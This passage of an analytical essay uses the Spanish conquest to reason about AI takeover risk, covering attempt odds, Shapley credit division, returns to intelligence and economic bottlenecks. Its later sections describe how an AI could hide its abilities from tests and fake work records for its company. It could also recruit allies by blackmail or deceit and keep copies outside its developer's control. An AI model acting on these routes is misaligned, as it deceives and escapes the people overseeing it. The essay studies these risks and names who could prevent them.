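| Falls by half | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Rises by a tenth, up to certainty | 83% | Over 99.9% | 100% |

When r is below 1, the overall chance can never exceed p/(1 − r), however many attempts there are. If defenders halve the chance each time, that limit is 20%, so most of the danger lies in the first few attempts. Defenders are much less protected if their learning slows down. If the chance fell to a half of its first value on the second attempt, a third on the third and so on, the overall chance would be 26% after ten attempts but about 76% after a million. Software could plausibly make a million attempts, which would be unrealistic for expeditions.

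For r to fall below 1, people have to notice a failed attempt, work out what happened and guard against more than the particular trick it used. If the attempt looks like an ordinary software fault, nobody will recognize it as a warning. Companies would also have to accept the cost of acting on the warning. Spanish adventurers kept sailing after other expeditions ended in disaster because each hoped to find the next Mexico, and a company that hears about a rival's near-disaster may likewise decide that its own system is different.

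The last row of the table is also possible, because later systems may learn from published accounts of earlier failures, as Spaniards learned from one another. Ten tries that start with a 10% chance of success, halved after each failure, have a 19% chance of producing at least one success. A single try at 50% is much better if the AI can wait for it, so an AI that understood this might not make early attempts. A long period without attempts would then be very weak evidence that people were safe. Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developer might replace it or a rival might act first, as Almagro did at Quito.

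## How the advantages depended on one another

Arms, allies and disease each helped the Spaniards more because of the other two. The Spaniards needed large numbers of allies to exploit the gaps their weapons opened, and by Townsend's account the weapons also helped to win those allies. Smallpox killed rulers, but Cortés could influence who replaced them only in towns that already wanted his support. Narváez and Soto took steel and horses to North America but found few willing allies and conquered nothing.

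It is natural to ask what share of the victory was due to each cause. For complementary causes, that question has no single answer.

### Adding and multiplying

If one person picks 30 baskets of apples and another picks 70, their shares of the harvest are 30% and 70%, and losing either person reduces the harvest by that person's share. The area of a field can't be divided into shares due to length and width, because the two are multiplied together and halving either one halves the area.

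A model that simply adds up the Spaniards' leads in intelligence, experience and technology treats steel as worth the same with or without everything else. If the advantages multiply, the balance of strength B looks more like this:

$$B = \left(\frac{I_S}{I_O}\right)^{a}\left(\frac{E_S}{E_O}\right)^{b}\left(\frac{T_S}{T_O}\right)^{c}$$

Here, I, E and T stand for intelligence, experience and technology, S and O for the Spaniards and their opponents, and a, b and c set how much each ratio matters. If both sides are equally intelligent, the first term is 1 whatever the value of a, so we still can't learn from the conquest how much intelligence matters. But a lead in intelligence would now help a side more if it was already well armed.

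Medical researchers have struggled with the same problem for decades. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, gives the example of phenylketonuria, which causes intellectual disability only in people who have a faulty gene and also eat phenylalanine, a component of most protein. Removing either the gene or the phenylalanine would prevent every case, so the disease is 100% genetic and 100% environmental. Krieger also describes Richard Doll and Richard Peto's famous table of the causes of cancer. Their best estimates in 1981 added up to 97%, and many readers took them for shares of a single total. In a 1985 version, Peto added a line giving the total as "200 or more".

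Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, analyze deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan. On their figures, ending smoking would prevent 46.8% of the deaths and ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6%, but ending both would prevent only 65.3%. Some deaths needed both habits, so the separate figures count them twice. Lee and Wu give the combination its own share, 27.1%, which brings the total to 100%. They leave open how to divide that share between smoking and betel.

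### Dividing the credit for Tenochtitlan

The table below gives a chance of taking Tenochtitlan for each combination of three factors. All the numbers are invented.

| Factors present | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None, or disease only | 0% |
| Arms only | 2% |
| Allies only | 4% |
| Arms and disease | 10% |
| Allies and disease | 20% |
| Arms and allies | 40% |
| All three | 70% |

Removing the allies lowers the chance from 70% to 10%, a loss of 60 of the 70 points, or 86%. Removing only arms loses 71% of the points, and removing only disease loses 43%. These shares add up to 200%. If we instead start with none of the three factors and add each one alone, their separate gains add up to only 6 of the 70 points, or 9%.

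The mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a way to divide such a total so that the shares add up. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, imagines the players joining a group one at a time in random order. Each player's value is the average amount it adds on joining:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\left[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\right]$$

Here v is what a group can achieve, P_i is the set of players who joined before player i, and the average runs over every possible order of joining. With three factors there are six orders.

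| Order of joining | Arms add | Allies add | Disease adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms, allies, disease | 2 | 38 | 30 |
| Arms, disease, allies | 2 | 60 | 8 |
| Allies, arms, disease | 36 | 4 | 30 |
| Allies, disease, arms | 50 | 4 | 16 |
| Disease, arms, allies | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Disease, allies, arms | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| **Average** | **25** | **31** | **14** |

The averages add up to 70. Shapley proved that only this rule meets a short list of fairness conditions, including that two players who always contribute the same amount get the same value. So anyone who accepts the conditions and the first table must accept the answer.

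Historians would disagree about the first table, though, and the method can't settle their disagreement. The method also weights every order equally, although in Mexico the arms came first, then the allies, then smallpox. In that order, disease adds 30 points, more than twice its average across all orders.

The method also assumes that we can remove one factor and leave the others in place. If Townsend is right that towns joined Cortés largely because of his weapons, an unarmed Cortés would have had few allies. If he would have had none, every combination with allies but no arms has the same chance of success as it would without the allies. Arms then get 32 points and allies 26, which reverses their ranking.

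Even the way we count factors changes the result. Suppose we split arms into swords and horses, each useless without the other. The war is the same, but swords and horses together now get 33 points where arms got 25, and allies fall from 31 to about 25. A historian who lists five kinds of Spanish equipment and one kind of ally therefore influences the result through the choice of categories.

How much credit a cause gets also depends on how scarce it is. In one of Shapley's examples, a pair of gloves is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. If one person has a left glove and two people have right gloves, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the others about 17 cents each, although a pair needs both kinds equally. Similarly, able commanders were essential in Mexico but not scarce, since every side had some. Without any ability to plan, the Spaniards would certainly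 have lost, so if we assign credit by imagining a cause removed, intelligence gets 100% of it. That is true but doesn't help with AI, where we need to know what extra intelligence adds when ordinary human intelligence is already there.

### Returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, suggests thinking about this as economists think about labour or land. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots hardly help. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes asking in each field how much being smarter helps and how soon, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. He guesses that five things limit them:

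- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, people take time to reply, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however intelligent they are.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and required trials slow things down.
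- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

A simple formula shows the effect of the first limit. If a project needs H months of thinking and W months of waiting, a mind that thinks s times as fast finishes in:

$$T = W + \frac{H}{s}$$

With six months of each, a person takes a year. Amodei imagines AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would cut the total to 6.6 months at 10 times and 6.1 months at 100 times. The first tenfold increase in speed brings most of the gain, and no further increase can cut the total below six months.

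But Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around these limits in the long run, for instance by inventing an experiment that reduces W because it needs no live animals. He thinks progress in biology depends heavily on a few tools, and that more talented researchers could find such tools at least ten times as fast. One of his examples is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. He also points out that the same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests skill. That is reasonable evidence, though a first success also brings money and better colleagues, which help with later ones. The conquistadors' record is weaker evidence of skill, since several who won in one place failed in another.

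Amodei is writing about the benefits of AI that respects human constraints, and he sets unaligned AI aside. For an AI trying to seize power, the other four limits matter more.

### Bottlenecks in growth and research

Economists have turned the idea of limiting factors into models. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. Let P and I be what the two sectors produce. In one simple case of such a model, where they are complements, total output is:

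$$Y = \frac{2PI}{P+I}$$

If P stays at 1 and I rises from 1 to 100, output rises from 1 to only 1.98, and it can never reach 2 however large I becomes. If the two were perfect substitutes, output would be (P + I)/2 and would rise to 50.5. Kording, who works on AI, and Marinescu, an economist, think much of the disagreement between their fields is about whether the two are closer to complements or substitutes. They assume complements in their main scenario, partly because a better lesson plan still needs a teacher and a classroom.

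Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the scarcest tasks "weak links". In their model, total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if output of every other task is unlimited. They estimate that 87% of American productivity growth in private business from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, even if machines had kept improving. They used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks people had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links.

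Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% growth by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario from a talk by Jones. Its forecast is higher mainly because it predicts earlier automation. Weak links can thus explain a slow start without ruling out very fast growth later.

AI research might have weak links of its own, which matters for takeover because an AI could become more intelligent by doing that research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers' work. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 if one can largely replace the other and 0 if companies need them in fixed proportions. Their first model gave 2.58. Their second, which assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as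 the biggest models, gave a result indistinguishable from 0. Both used the same 27 yearly observations from four companies. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone is plausible under the first estimate but not the second. The data can't show which estimate is right, especially since Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing.

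Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating many weak researchers as equal to one strong one, since no number of first-year students would do the work of the best AI researchers. His model has two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each unit of computing on those tasks. For each, a return r says how many times it doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating, with no extra computers or people, only if:

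$$\min(r_{\text{efficiency}},\, r_{\text{capability}}) > 1$$

The smaller of the two returns determines the outcome, so a high return on one can't make up for a low return on the other. Tadepalli's best estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both are above 1, the first only barely, but they are so uncertain that an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. His model leaves out the computing needed to run experiments and train new systems, so the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second model could still prevent an explosion that Tadepalli's model allows.

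None of this makes people safe from an attack. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers, because breaking one link can disable a whole chain. Someone with a powerful AI might only need to hack the financial system to cause widespread disruption. Pizarro likewise paralysed much of the Inca state for months by capturing one man, Atahualpa. Holding power is harder than disrupting it, though, because whoever takes over depends on the same chain. An AI that wrecked the power grid, for example, would lose its own electricity.

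### Getting what it lacks

The best reply to the argument from bottlenecks is that they would delay a takeover but not prevent it, because a smart enough agent can acquire whatever it lacks. Similarly, another pilot is useful to an air force with too few planes if the pilot can buy, build or steal one. An agent without an army can recruit people who have one or persuade a government to build one. It can gain experience by practising where failure does little harm, and share what it learns among all its copies. It can design better technology and offer it to people with factories. It can also wait to act openly until it has everything else it needs. Each gain helps with the next, since money pays for computers, computers run more copies, and the copies produce inventions to trade for help.

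If the reply is right, intelligence matters more because advantages multiply. Suppose an agent's power is its intelligence times its technology times its allies. Doubling intelligence alone doubles its power. If twice the intelligence also brings twice the technology and twice the allies, its power rises eightfold.

Karnofsky describes in Cold Takes how this might start, assuming that many AIs want to overthrow humanity and work together. They could recruit people with money, blackmail, lies or a sincere promise to treat helpers well after taking over. The helpers would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities might not notice that AIs controlled the base. Other AIs could stay on a company's computers and fake evidence that they were doing its work. Once a base had powerful weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack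 some small countries. Karnofsky compares the AIs to rebels who avoid hopeless uprisings but all fight once they see a chance to win, so there might be little warning.

How convincing this is depends on the advantage in question. The speeds in this table are rough guesses.

| Advantage | How an AI could get it | How fast | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Practise on copies of real systems, and pool the lessons | Hours for hacking, much longer for politics | Developers, by limiting what their systems can run and share |
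| Technology | Invent it, steal it, or get people to build it | Days for software, months or years for hardware | Manufacturers, governments and security teams |
| Surprise | Hide its abilities and choose the moment | At once, if tests miss the abilities | Developers and outside testers |
| Allies | Pay, threaten, persuade or deceive people | Hours for a hired helper, perhaps years for a government | Banks, police, rival states and the people it approaches |
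| A crisis | Wait for one, or cause one | Impossible to predict | Governments, health agencies and laboratories |
| Second chances | Keep copies outside its developer's control | Hours after an escape | Companies that run data centres |

The reply is strongest for software, which an AI can design, test and copy without anyone's help, and weakest for what an AI needs at the beginning. It needs money to pay allies. Earning money in secret requires computers that nobody can shut down, and getting those probably requires allies. At each step, somebody could refuse to help or report the AI. A bank might question a payment, or a company renting out servers might check who the customer is.

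Karnofsky has a good answer, which is that the AI may never have to start from nothing. People are likely to put AI systems to work across the economy, perhaps running robots and weapons, because it is profitable. The AIs could then acquire most of what they need for a takeover by doing their jobs well. If so, the people best placed to prevent one are those deciding how much control to give AI, and they would have to decide before they saw any sign of trouble.

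Another common hope is that AIs belonging to rival companies and governments would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this fails if the AIs have more in common with each other than with their owners and are willing to cooperate. Whether they would cooperate depends on their goals, not only on their intelligence.

### Found and made

The Spaniards found most of their advantages. Other people had developed their weapons, smallpox arrived by accident, and both empires already had local enemies.

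Cortés got some of what he lacked, including more men, horses and a fleet, but the horses were already for sale and his shipbuilder knew how to build ships. He had no lead in raw intelligence, so these successes are also poor evidence about what such a lead could produce. They do show that people of ordinary ability can gather a great deal in two years when others are willing to supply it.

Narváez's men had to make much more for themselves. Stranded on the Florida coast in 1528, they turned stirrups and spurs into nails and tools, made ropes from horsehair and sails from their shirts, and built five boats in about six weeks. The boats floated, but the men had little fresh water and nobody who could navigate, and nearly all of them died.
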